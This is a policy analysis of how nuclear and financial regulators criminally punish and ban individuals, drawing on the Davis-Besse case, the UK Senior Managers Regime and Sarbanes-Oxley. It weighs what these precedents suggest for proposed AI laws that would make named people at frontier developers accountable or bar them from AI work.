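| Breaking the rules while building a reactor or supplying its parts, if this impairs or could impair a basic safety component | Knowledge and wilfulness | Up to 2 years |
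| Breaking safety rules as an Energy Department contractor, if this causes or would have caused a nuclear incident | Knowledge and wilfulness | Up to 2 years; up to 5 for a later offence |
| Disclosing secret nuclear data | Reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Up to 10 years; up to life with intent |

The U.S. Code's *Prohibitions governing atomic weapons* applies the weapons offence to people "inside or outside of the United States". Congress set the 25-year minimum in 2004, when the ordinary maximum was 10 years. That minimum is longer than the 20 years that Sanders and Casar justify by comparison with the penalty for the weapons offence.

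Section 223 of the Atomic Energy Act covers wilful violations that have no penalty of their own. In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, Congress added a separate rule for directors, officers and employees of firms that build reactors or supply their parts. Suppose a supplier's manager ships a shutdown valve that she knows breaks the safety rules. She can be guilty even if an inspector rejects the valve before anyone installs it, because the offence includes violations that could have caused a significant impairment if undetected. She faces up to two years in prison, a fine of up to $25,000 for each day of the violation, or both. Firms must post the text of this rule prominently at construction sites and component factories, so she would find it hard to claim she did not know about it.

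The general part of section 223 uses the word "willfully" alone. In their enforcement policy, nuclear regulators interpret that word more broadly than federal criminal courts usually do, to include "careless disregard for requirements". A prosecutor could try to use the broader meaning in a criminal trial, but this would be much harder under the rule for builders and suppliers, which requires proof that the person acted "knowingly and willfully".

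The secrecy offence comes closest to punishing carelessness, because it can apply to someone who had reason to believe something but didn't believe it. An AI version could cover an engineer who gives model weights to a stranger despite obvious signs that the stranger works for a foreign government. It would not cover running a model carelessly, just as the nuclear offence doesn't cover running a reactor carelessly.

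Nuclear law also requires individuals to report safety defects. Under the U.S. Code's *Compliance with safety regulations*, a director or responsible officer who obtains information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard must notify the regulator. Those who knowingly and consciously fail to do so face a civil penalty. California's SB 53, by contrast, places its reporting duty only on the developer.

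### The deliberate misconduct rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, can't convict anyone of a crime, but it can bar people from licensed work. Until 1991 it could issue orders only to licence holders. If a plant dismissed an engineer for misconduct, he could take a job at another plant without the Commission knowing about the job or the new employer knowing about his past. The Commission's *Deliberate Misconduct Rule and Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness* (2014) explains that the Commission wrote the deliberate misconduct rule partly to close this gap.

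The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Deliberate misconduct* rule covers companies that hold or are applying for a licence, their employees, and the contractors, suppliers and consultants who knowingly provide goods or services for the licensed work. It bars them from deliberate misconduct that puts the company in violation of a rule or licence condition, or would have if it had not been detected. It also bars them from deliberately submitting information they know is incomplete or inaccurate in a way that matters to the Commission.

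Misconduct is deliberate if the person intentionally acts, or fails to act, knowing that this would cause the company to violate its legal duties or that it breaches a company procedure, instruction, contract or policy. A technician who signs for a valve inspection that he knows he skipped can therefore be liable even if he has never read a federal regulation, provided that skipping the inspection puts the plant in violation. He isn't liable if he missed a valve but honestly believes that he checked them all. He also isn't liable if he suspects that he missed one and doesn't bother to go back, because the rule requires knowledge and he was only reckless.

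The Commission originally wanted to cover that last technician. Its 1990 draft rule included "careless disregard", which it described as reckless disregard or callous indifference towards one's responsibilities or the consequences of one's actions. Commenters warned that this would discourage people from taking nuclear jobs, and the Commission dropped the term from the final rule.

In 2014 the Commission proposed a smaller extension, to people who believe that a violation is highly probable and deliberately avoid finding out. Five of the six commenters objected that officials would struggle to distinguish deliberate ignorance from ordinary carelessness. The Commission dropped the idea in its *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (2015). It expected that evidence of deliberate ignorance would usually also help to prove actual knowledge, so the change would rarely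 affect the outcome of a case. The federal rules for newer kinds of reactor contained the same deliberate misconduct standard in June 2026, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

Reactor operators hold personal licences, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Federal Register Notice of Changes* confirms that the Commission can act against these operators without finding deliberate misconduct. The Commission can also penalise a company whose employees were careless, and the company can dismiss those employees.

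### How the Commission bars someone

A ban normally begins with an investigation. If the staff conclude that someone broke the rule, they issue a written order stating the charges, the length of the ban and how to request a hearing. The person can ordinarily contest the order before it takes effect, but the staff can make it effective immediately if the violation was wilful or if public health, safety or interest requires it.

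Someone under an immediate ban has 20 days to respond, unless the Commission allows longer, and can ask for a quick ruling on whether the ban should apply while the case continues. The request must include evidence that the order rests on suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. The staff must then show "adequate evidence" for the order, a lower standard than "more likely than not". The judge generally rules within 15 days, and the 2015 rule made clear that the judge can hear live witnesses.

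These challenges can succeed. In 2020 the Commission barred Joseph Shea, a manager at the Tennessee Valley Authority, over the dismissal of an employee who had raised workplace concerns. A three-judge panel voted two to one to lift the order's immediate effect, according to the law-firm newsletter *Nuclear Employer Alert*.

The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of administrative judges, holds the full hearing, and the staff must prove that their case is more likely than not to be true. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the decision, and the barred person can then go to a federal appeals court. When the Commission wrote these procedures in 1992, it accepted that people could lose their jobs while their cases were pending, but it put public safety first.

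### The hole in the reactor head

David Geisen was a manager at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, on Lake Erie near Toledo, Ohio. The appeals court's opinion in his case, attached to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff's Motion to Strike Portions of David Geisen's Notice* (2010), describes what went wrong at the plant.

The reactor sat in a steel vessel filled with water that contained boric acid. Sixty-nine tubes, called nozzles, passed through the vessel's lid, or head, so that operators could lower control rods into the core. Stainless steel protected the inside of the vessel, but the outside was carbon steel, which boric acid corrodes. If a nozzle cracked, the escaping water would turn to steam and leave the acid on the head.

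In 2001, the operator of a similar plant in South Carolina found cracks running around its nozzles. Such a crack could cause a nozzle to blow out of the head and the reactor to lose its coolant. In August the Commission told operators of high-risk plants to describe their past inspections, and it wanted them to inspect every nozzle by 31 December. Davis-Besse's operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown in April 2002 because stopping early would be expensive.

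The company was in difficulty because its past inspections had been poor. Inspectors pushed a camera through small holes around the bottom of the head, and by 2000 boric acid deposits blocked five of the 18 holes. Andrew Siemaszko, the engineer in charge of that year's cleaning, put a hold on the head, requiring action before the plant restarted. Geisen removed the hold, writing that workers would clean off all the deposits first, but some remained when the plant restarted.

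In autumn 2001 the company sent the Commission a series of letters about these inspections. In one, it wrote that inspectors had viewed 45 of the 69 nozzles in 2000. An expert who later reviewed the videos nozzle by nozzle found that only 23 were visible, and only five clearly enough for the kind of examination the Commission wanted. Geisen told officials on a conference call that inspectors had covered the whole head, which was false. He also wrote captions for a set of "representative" photographs that left out the largest deposits. In November he played inspection videos for officials, one of whom recalled that he skipped the 2000 tape because it was "even worse".

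The Commission let the plant run until 16 February 2002. The inspection that followed found five cracked nozzles, and when one of them moved, workers discovered by chance a cavity the size of a football. Acid had eaten through the carbon steel of the reactor's 6.5-inch-thick head, leaving only the stainless-steel lining, at most about a third of an inch thick, to hold in the coolant.

### Who was punished

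In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. EHS Today's *FirstEnergy Fined $28 Million for Hiding Davis-Besse Damage from NRC* (2006) calls this the largest fine ever levied against a nuclear plant operator. The company admitted that employees acting on its behalf had knowingly made false statements to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, according to Corporate Crime Reporter (2006).

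A grand jury indicted Geisen, Siemaszko and a contractor, Rodney Cook, for concealing facts from the Commission and lying to it. Prosecutors charged them under the general federal law on false statements, not the Atomic Energy Act. The Act's separate rule for directors, officers and employees covers firms that build or supply reactors, so it didn't apply to people who worked for a reactor's operator.

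Four other employees avoided trial by signing agreements with prosecutors. One was Prasoon Goyal, an engineer who had warned colleagues about the deposits and questioned a draft's claim that inspectors had seen 95% of the nozzles. He was uncomfortable with the company's first letter but signed the cover sheet that listed its reviewers. An engineer who objects to a release and then carries it out leaves a similar record of doubt and consent.

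Geisen rejected a similar agreement, which would have required him to admit knowingly causing false statements. He testified that the statements were wrong but that he hadn't known it at the time. The jury acquitted Cook and convicted Geisen on three counts, in what the trial judge called "a close case". The Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008) lists his sentence as four months of home confinement, three years of probation, 200 hours of community service and a $7,500 fine. The court also barred him from working for any organisation with a Commission licence during his probation. A separate jury convicted Siemaszko on three counts.

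Everyone who stood trial was an engineer, a manager or a contractor. The charges were all about what people had told the regulator, and nobody was tried for running a reactor with a corroding head.

### Convicted in court, cleared by the regulator

The Commission had already barred Geisen from the industry for five years, with immediate effect, on 4 January 2006. He didn't contest the immediate effect, although almost four years had passed since the discovery of the cavity. He requested a full hearing in February, and the Board granted his request in March. In the same decision, the Board granted hearings to two other former Davis-Besse employees under similar orders (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2006). The Commission therefore issued at least three bans over Davis-Besse, but these cases don't show how often it bars people overall.

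After the jury convicted Geisen, the Commission's staff argued that he could no longer deny the same wrongdoing before the Board. The trial judge had told jurors they could convict him if he knew the statements were false or if he had been deliberately ignorant, and the verdict didn't specify which. Only actual knowledge would have broken the Commission's rule, so a majority of the Board refused to treat the conviction as proof. It examined the evidence for itself and set the ban aside in August 2009. The commissioners upheld that decision in 2010.

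A jury had thus found Geisen guilty beyond reasonable doubt, while the regulator cleared him under a lower standard of proof. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the jury could convict him on either of two theories, while the Board could bar him on only one. Six weeks before the commissioners' decision, the appeals court had found enough evidence for the jury to convict him on either theory. The Board heard the evidence separately and wasn't persuaded that he had known.

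The five-year ban had already been in force for more than three and a half years when the Board set it aside. The probation order barred him separately, and the Board had no power to lift it. In 2011 the Board also refused to make the government pay his legal fees, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2011).

Siemaszko settled instead. He accepted a ban until April 2010 and agreed to notify the Commission within 20 days of taking any regulated job after that, explaining why it should trust him to comply (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Atomic Safety and Licensing Board Approves Settlement in Siemaszko Case*). A settlement like this lets the Commission supervise a person's return to work, which a simple fixed-term ban doesn't.

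### Does frontier AI resemble nuclear power?

The situation at Davis-Besse would be familiar at an AI company. An early shutdown would have cost a lot of money, the regulator depended on the company's account of its own tests, and the engineers who knew the most didn't present to officials. But nuclear regulators have several advantages that AI regulators lack.

A company needs a licence to run a commercial reactor in the United States, and the people who operate the controls need their own. Employment bans are easy to enforce because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission knows which companies to watch. No American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, and AI engineers don't hold personal licences.

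Banning someone from every licensed nuclear plant nearly ends their access to reactors, because a reactor needs uranium fuel, which is hard to make and easy to detect. An excluded AI engineer may be able to continue at home with an open model. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium fuel in AI, but they have many innocent uses, and a person with stolen weights needs far fewer of them than the developer did.

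Engineering standards are clearer for nuclear reactors than for AI models. The Davis-Besse reactor had 69 nozzles, so an expert could tell a jury how many the inspectors had seen. There is no agreed number of tests that makes an AI model safe to release, and developers largely write their own safety frameworks. But nuclear standards were less settled than they look. In the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that any leak from a cracked nozzle would be obvious long before it became dangerous, and it had to reconsider after cracks were found in South Carolina.

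The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Frontier AI developers have no resident government inspectors, although several voluntarily let a federal body test their models. Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems, as they did at Davis-Besse, where a cavity grew in the reactor vessel head for years.

### Recklessness or knowledge?

Nuclear law gives little support for making it a crime to recklessly break AI safety rules, and none for a 20-year sentence. The Atomic Energy Act reserves its longest sentences for people who knowingly deal in weapons or intend to injure the country. Someone who wilfully breaks an ordinary safety regulation without that intent faces up to two years in prison. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also twice considered and rejected a lower standard for employment bans.

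Its reasons also apply to AI. If skilled people avoid nuclear jobs because an honest mistake might look like careless disregard, plants become less safe, and AI safety teams could lose people in the same way. In a related argument, Geisen's lawyers ​wrote in a Supreme Court brief published by NACDL, the criminal defence lawyers' association, that thousands of mid-level managers deal with government officials every day, and that a doctrine of deliberate ignorance could make criminals of those who merely prepare badly. The Court declined to hear the case.

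But the Commission can set a demanding standard for punishing individuals because it has other ways to deal with carelessness. It can refuse or revoke a plant's licence, order a shutdown, or act against a careless operator's personal licence. An AI regulator without those powers would have to rely more on penalties for individuals. If it had to prove knowledge, managers could protect themselves by not looking closely at test results.

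Geisen's case shows how requiring proof of knowledge can make a ban harder to uphold. Under the Commission's 1990 draft, the staff would have needed to prove only that he carelessly disregarded whether his statements were accurate, and the ban might well have survived. He was presenting inspection results to a safety regulator and, by his own account, hadn't watched the videos in full.

The fairness of a recklessness standard for AI managers depends on how specific the rule is. The standard would be reasonable for a duty such as giving the regulator complete test results, because anyone preparing the report can check it against the records. It would be much less reasonable for a duty to make a model "safe", because a regulator could call almost any wrong judgement reckless afterwards. The nuclear precedent clearly supports requiring knowledge, rather than just recklessness, for the longest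 prison sentences.

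## How does financial regulation punish and exclude individuals?

Under British law, a senior banker can go to prison for up to seven years for a decision that causes a bank to fail. This offence, in section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, is probably the closest existing model for a crime of reckless management at an AI company. But no one appears to have been prosecuted under it since it took effect in March 2016. Financial regulators far more often fine people or bar them from the industry, which doesn't require a conviction.

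### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The offence applies to senior managers of British banks, building societies and certain large investment firms. Prosecutors must prove that:

- the manager took or agreed to a decision about how to run the business, or failed to take steps she could have taken to prevent it
- she was aware at the time that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail
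- her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in her position
- carrying out the decision did cause the institution to fail

The second and third requirements of Section 36 are close to awareness and gross deviation in the Model Penal Code, although the section doesn't use the word "reckless". The British offence is easier to prove in one way, because the risk need not be "substantial". It also covers silence, so a finance director who knows that a takeover could cause the bank to fail, and doesn't object when the board approves it, can be as guilty as the chief executive who proposed it.

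The last requirement makes the offence much narrower, because a manager who gambles with the bank commits no crime under section 36 if the gamble succeeds.

The law grew out of the collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which the government part-nationalised during the financial crisis. In a report on the failure, a regulator questioned whether senior bankers' rewards reflected the wider damage they could cause. The UK government's *Sanctions for the directors of failed banks* (2012) took up that question. After the LIBOR scandal, in which banks had manipulated a benchmark interest rate, Parliament set up a commission on banking standards in July 2012, according to the UK Parliament's *Banking Commission publishes report on changing banking for good* (2013).

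The commission recommended a crime of reckless misconduct in managing a bank. Its chairman, Andrew Tyrie, called personal accountability "little more than an illusion in many parts of banking", according to Pioneers Post's *Sanctions and whistle-blower safety to change banking culture* (2013). The crime Parliament enacted covers only misconduct that causes a bank to fail, so it excludes managers who recklessly harm customers at a bank that survives.

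### Why nobody has faced trial under section 36

Lawyers doubted from the start that the offence would produce many cases. City A.M.'s *Jail bankers for failure?* predicted that it might be "a paper tiger", because prosecutors would struggle to prove what a manager knew and managers of a bank in trouble have to make hard decisions quickly. The need to act quickly is a good defence for someone trying to save a bank over a weekend, but a much weaker one for a takeover that the board discussed for months. The Law Gazette expected arguments over who counts as a senior manager and whether that person had delegated the decision.

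Proving causation may be a bigger obstacle than either. A bank can fail because of bad loans, a falling market and a run by depositors all at once, and a jury would have to connect the failure to a particular decision.

There have also been few bank failures to prosecute. In March 2023 the Bank of England used its rescue powers to sell Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary to HSBC for £1. That probably counts as a failure under the act, whose definition includes the use of such powers. But the trouble started with investment decisions at the parent bank in California, and section 36 covers only decisions about the business of British institutions.

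The offence might not even have covered RBS. Under the act, a bank fails if it enters insolvency, if the authorities use their formal rescue powers, or if the deposit-insurance scheme treats it as unable to pay its customers. In 2008 the government kept RBS out of insolvency by buying shares in it. A similar rescue today might also protect the managers from prosecution.

An early objection was that the threat of prison would do harm even if nobody was jailed. PoliticsHome's *New criminal sanctions will not stop banks failing* reports warnings that a reasonable decision can look reckless in hindsight, and that good candidates might refuse to run a struggling bank. The requirement that conduct fall "far below" the expected standard partly addresses the concern about hindsight. The concern about recruitment is harder to dismiss, and it would also apply to anyone asked to take over safety at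 an AI developer after a serious incident.

### Managers with their names on a list

The Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, is meant to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run the regime. A firm needs their approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role, and it must keep a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities.

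If the firm then breaks a rule in her area, the regulators can fine or suspend her under the "duty of responsibility". They have to show that she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. They don't have to prove that she knew about it. The 2013 Act originally required the manager to prove that she had taken reasonable steps, much as Slabe's proposed AI offence would require of a company. Parliament moved the burden of proof to the regulators in 2016.

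Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a law-firm analysis from May 2026, found that the regime had helped firms define who does what but hadn't noticeably increased enforcement against individuals. There had been no cases under the duty of responsibility.

The regulators have instead used a related set of conduct rules, for example after a failure at TSB, a British bank. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which broke down and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier was ready to run the system. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

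Section 36 couldn't have applied to Abarca, because TSB survived. The conduct rule applied to him without any claim that he had lied or meant to hurt anyone. The vice-president in the earlier example scheduled a launch without reading the report that the model could escape. A similar rule would cover her if she should have read it.

### British prohibition orders

The FCA and the PRA can also issue a prohibition order, which bars someone from some or all regulated financial work because they are not "fit and proper". The test covers honesty and competence, among other things. The order usually has no end date, but the person can apply to have it lifted. They can also challenge it in the Upper Tribunal, an independent court, before it takes effect.

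The FCA can impose such a ban for recklessness, as it did with Jes Staley, the former chief executive of Barclays. In 2023 it decided to ban him from senior roles and fine him £1.8 million because it found that he had recklessly approved a letter to the regulator containing misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, the convicted sex offender. The tribunal upheld the ban in June 2025 but cut the fine to about £1.1 million.

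The FCA didn't have to prove that Staley actually knew the letter was misleading, whereas David Geisen's ban from the nuclear industry failed for lack of proof of actual knowledge.

### What Britain is now cutting

Employers must certify every year that staff below the senior managers who could do serious harm, such as traders and financial advisers, are fit for their jobs. This group is much larger than the senior managers. National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) reports that the regulators proposed in October 2026 to abolish this certification system. The same proposals would let firms appoint some senior managers, such as the head of internal audit, by notifying the regulators instead of waiting for approval. Chief executives and chief risk officers would still need approval. Chief operations officers would too, partly because of the risks from AI and cyberattacks.

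Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026) reports that the whole regime covers about 139,000 people and costs firms £434.5 million a year, and that the FCA expects the proposed reforms to cut this cost by around 53%. Firms told the Treasury that certificates had become a formality and that re-certification meant thousands of assessments with little benefit, according to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Most of the named respondents were firms and trade bodies, which bear the cost. But the basic complaint is plausible, since an employer that certifies its own staff every year will rarely learn anything new about them.

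Some objections to the cuts are also plausible. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* warned that replacing approval with notification could let unsuitable people in. The cuts would also remove a public directory of staff who now need certificates. Employers would no longer have to get references from a previous employer for those staff, though they still would for senior managers.

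The changes depend on the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026), which had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons on 27 November 2026. The regulators hope to bring in the new rules in the second half of 2027. The government is determined to cut costs but is still keeping named senior managers and the duty of responsibility, which suggests that an AI law should copy these parts first.

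### Removing American bankers

The main American power to exclude bankers is in section 1818(e) of title 12 of the US Code. A federal banking regulator can remove someone from a bank and bar them from the rest of the industry if it proves three things:

- **Conduct.** The person broke a law, regulation or written order, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a duty of loyalty or care to the bank.
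- **Effect.** The bank lost money or probably will, its depositors' interests suffered or could have suffered, or the person gained something.
- **Culpability.** The conduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

Suppose a lending manager approves $40 million in loans to a property developer without checking whether he can repay them. This is an unsafe practice, and the bank will probably lose money. If examiners warned her twice and she carried on, she has shown continuing disregard, which a federal appeals court described in *Grubb v. FDIC* (1994) as voluntary conduct over a period of time with heedless indifference to the consequences. The regulator can't bar her on this ground if she did it once, after misreading a form.

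That standard is close to recklessness and falls between the nuclear rule, which requires knowledge, and the British duty, which a person breaches simply by failing to take reasonable steps. It would suit AI managers fairly well, because one who ignores repeated warnings about the same test environment looks a lot like the lender.

The power also covers outside lawyers, accountants and other contractors who knowingly or recklessly took part in serious misconduct that harmed the bank or was likely to. The regulator can still start a case up to six years after a person leaves.

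The regulator first serves a notice of charges. The person can have a hearing before an administrative judge, and the agency then makes the final decision, which a federal appeals court can review. In an urgent case the agency can suspend someone before the hearing. Many people agree to a ban without a hearing. John Stumpf, for example, was chief executive of Wells Fargo while employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2020 he accepted a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty, but he didn't go to prison.

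A banned person who knowingly takes part in running a bank commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a $1 million fine. This structure is attractive for an AI law because the regulator handles the difficult question of whether someone is safe to employ, using the civil standard of proof. Criminal courts then have to decide only the simpler question of whether that person knowingly broke the ban.

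### Company directors and brokers

Banks need permission to operate, but some bans work where nobody needs a licence. Although almost anyone can become a director of a British company, a court can disqualify a director of an insolvent company for 2 to 15 years if her conduct makes her unfit to manage a company. A public register lists disqualified directors.

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can ask a court to bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer or director of a public company. The judge must find that the person is unfit, a standard Congress lowered from "substantial unfitness" in 2002. Brokers must register with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision. FINRA can bar a broker for breaking its rules, or just for refusing to answer its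 investigators' questions.

| Ban | Main ground | Length | If the person breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK prohibition order | Not fit and proper for regulated work | Usually indefinite | Criminal fine |
| UK director disqualification | Unfit conduct at an insolvent company | 2 to 15 years | Up to 2 years in prison |
| US banking prohibition | Conduct, effect and culpability | Indefinite unless regulators consent to a return | Up to 5 years in prison |
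| SEC officer and director bar | Securities fraud and unfitness | Set by the judge, and can be permanent | Contempt of court |
| FINRA bar | Serious breach of brokerage rules | Usually indefinite | No separate crime, but brokerage firms can't employ the person |

These bans are routine. The SEC obtained 133 officer and director bars in the year to September 2023, its highest total in a decade, and 124 the year after. FINRA barred 386 people in 2018, or about 1 in every 1,600 registered brokers. Britain disqualified about 1,200 directors in the year to March 2024, many of them for abusing pandemic loans.

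A narrowly worded ban can be easy to avoid. Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, settled fraud charges with the SEC in March 2018 and accepted a 10-year bar from running public companies. Theranos was private, so she remained its chief executive until prosecutors charged her that June. A ban with the same wording would not stop someone from running a privately owned AI developer.

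### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 906 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that each periodic financial report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects.

The act has two levels of punishment for a false certificate. An executive who signs knowing that the report doesn't meet those requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. One who does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million. The difference between the two levels is unclear. If wilfulness means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, nearly every executive who knowingly signs a false certificate will face the higher penalty. An AI law with two levels should base the higher one on something a jury can see, such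 as whether the false certificate hid a danger to life.

Neither level covers recklessness, so a chief executive who signs without reading the report is guilty only if a prosecutor can show that she knew it was wrong or deliberately avoided finding out.

Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under section 906. His hospital company, HealthSouth, had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud, and several testified that Scrushy had directed it. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. Two years later he settled a civil case with the SEC, paying $81 million and accepting a ban of at least five years on running public companies.

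Prosecutors have rarely used section 906 since, and usually alongside ordinary fraud charges that would support a long sentence anyway. The certificate's main value may be that a chief executive who has to sign it tends to first ask her subordinates for signed assurances of their own, which create a record of who knew what.

### Where dismissed advisers go

The best evidence on what happens when an industry relies on employers to remove offenders comes from American financial advisers. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses FINRA's public records of about 1.2 million people registered between 2005 and 2015. Its definition of misconduct includes settled customer complaints, regulatory sanctions, and dismissals after allegations of wrongdoing.

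About 7% of financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms more than 15% did. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Roughly half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The share was only slightly higher, at about 52%, among advisers who left a firm without any misconduct that year. In total, about 72 of every 100 advisers who committed misconduct either kept their jobs or found new ones in the industry within a year. The new jobs tended to be at less reputable firms that employed more people with misconduct records.

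Some of the 7% may have done little wrong, because a firm may settle a weak complaint when fighting it would cost more. Selling an unsuitable investment to a pensioner is also very different from releasing a dangerous AI model, and the study doesn't measure whether formal bars work.

Many brokerage firms hired advisers with records of misconduct, even though they could look up those records for free. This counts against the common argument that an employment ban is unnecessary because no one would hire an engineer who had been dismissed for breaking safety rules. An AI developer in a hurry might even prefer an engineer known for going ahead before tests were finished.

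### Is an AI company enough like a bank?

The financial system relies on registers of individuals and a settled standard of care, and AI has no equivalent of either. Brokers and senior bankers are listed on registers, where regulators can find them and employers can check them. Many of the rules are decades old, and a court deciding whether a loan was unsafe can ask what a careful banker would have done.

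Harm is also easier to identify in finance than in AI. A bank's losses appear in its accounts, and section 36 can define failure by referring to insolvency law. An AI model that nearly escapes may cause no measurable harm. An AI offence should therefore not copy section 36's requirement that an institution fail, though actual harm could justify a longer sentence.

AI is easier to regulate than finance in one respect, because a regulator would have fewer people to track. Britain's financial regime covers 139,000 people. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and if ten developers each named 15 senior managers, the total would be 150.

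### What could work without licences

Lawmakers could make named individuals responsible without creating a licensing system. A law such as SB 53, which already identifies large developers by computing power and revenue, could require them to name the people responsible for testing, security, incident reporting and release, and to send the list to the state. Those people could then be put under the British duty to take reasonable steps, with fines instead of prison for breaching it.

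A certificate would be nearly as simple. Before each release, the chief executive and the head of safety could certify that the required tests were complete and that the regulator had every result. Knowingly signing a false certificate would be a crime, and signing one recklessly, which Sarbanes-Oxley does not cover, could be a lesser offence.

The rules for banning company directors are a better model for AI bans than the rules for brokers. A legislature could let a court bar someone from specified work at large frontier developers after a finding like the one in section 1818(e), and publish the names of those barred. Developers would have to check the list before hiring, but people not on it wouldn't need permission to work in AI.

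Brokerage firms must tell FINRA why a broker left, usually within 30 days. AI developers could have a similar duty when someone leaves after breaking a safety rule, so that a resignation or quiet settlement doesn't hide what happened. But a company could use the notice to blacklist an employee who had reported the company to the authorities, so the employee should see the notice and be able to add a reply. A deliberately false notice should carry a penalty.

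A ban for breaking AI safety rules would have to cover more than employment, because a barred executive could otherwise come back as a consultant, an investor with a say in releases, or an unpaid adviser to her successor. To prevent this, American banking law forbids a banned person to participate "in any manner" in running a bank.

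## Could a person be banned from working in AI?

A legislature could ban people from AI work, but it would have to write a ban that doesn't depend on licences. The usual method is to take away a licence, as a regulator can when a doctor or a reactor operator breaks the rules. Nobody needs a licence to train or test AI models.

Licensing companies wouldn't keep reckless engineers out of AI. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the new department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). If the department revoked a company's charter, the engineers who had caused the trouble could move to another chartered company.

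The bill could ban some people from the AI industry for 10 years and send others to prison for recklessly breaking certain provisions, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The News International's *Democrats propose AI training permits with up to 20 years in prison* describes the ban as a disqualification for "individual employees". The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders didn't mention the ban in its early summary of the bill.

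Tom's Guide reports that the prison terms are for certain decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals, so ordinary employees would apparently face the ban instead. If so, an employee who secretly trained a prohibited system would be barred from AI work but not imprisoned. An executive could serve two years in prison and then return to running an AI company, while the engineer who followed her orders was barred for ten years. The ban should cover executives too, because they can repeat the violation through other people.

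Sanders intends to revive the bill when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The Standard notes that the Trump administration's Executive Order 14409, by contrast, rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. The order doesn't bind Congress, but a ban that doesn't rely on licences would be easier to reconcile with it.

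### Who would impose the ban?

A court could ban a person from AI work after a conviction. Federal judges already have a weak version of this power. As a condition of probation or supervised release, they can bar an offender from an occupation closely related to the crime, usually for no more than five years. One such order barred David Geisen from nuclear work during his probation.

Drug law goes further. In the late 1980s, investigators found that makers of generic drugs had bribed officials and faked test results. Congress responded in 1992 with a law requiring the Food and Drug Administration to permanently bar anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with drug approval or regulation. The person can't work "in any capacity" for a company that has a drug approved or under review. This is a useful precedent for AI because most people at drug companies, like those at AI companies,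 don't hold personal licences.

Requiring a conviction protects people well against a mistaken or malicious ban, but it is slow. The Massey investigation took more than five years, and an AI engineer could work on several generations of models in that time. A ban that requires a conviction would also be of little use today, because recklessly breaking an AI safety rule isn't yet a crime.

A regulator could ban a person from AI work after a hearing. Nuclear and banking regulators can impose bans in their own industries on the civil standard of proof, without waiting for prosecutors. An AI regulator would need investigators and independent hearing officers. The United States has no such agency, but the department proposed in the Sanders-Casar bill could become one.

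The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* complicates this design. The Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't fine Jarkesy for fraud in its own tribunal because he had a right to a jury. The Commission had also barred him from parts of the securities industry, but the Court based its decision on the fine. An AI agency that wanted to impose both a fine and a ban might therefore have to seek the fine in court.

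**A duty on employers.** The government could publish a list of people and forbid frontier developers to give them certain work. American health care has a list like this. Federal programmes such as Medicare won't pay for anything a listed person provides, and a hospital can face a penalty for employing someone it knows or should know is listed. Hospitals therefore check the list routinely.

A list is a good way to enforce bans, but somebody has to decide who goes on it. Leaving that to developers would be a bad idea because they could blacklist an employee they found troublesome without a hearing. If they agreed among themselves who not to hire, they might also break antitrust law.

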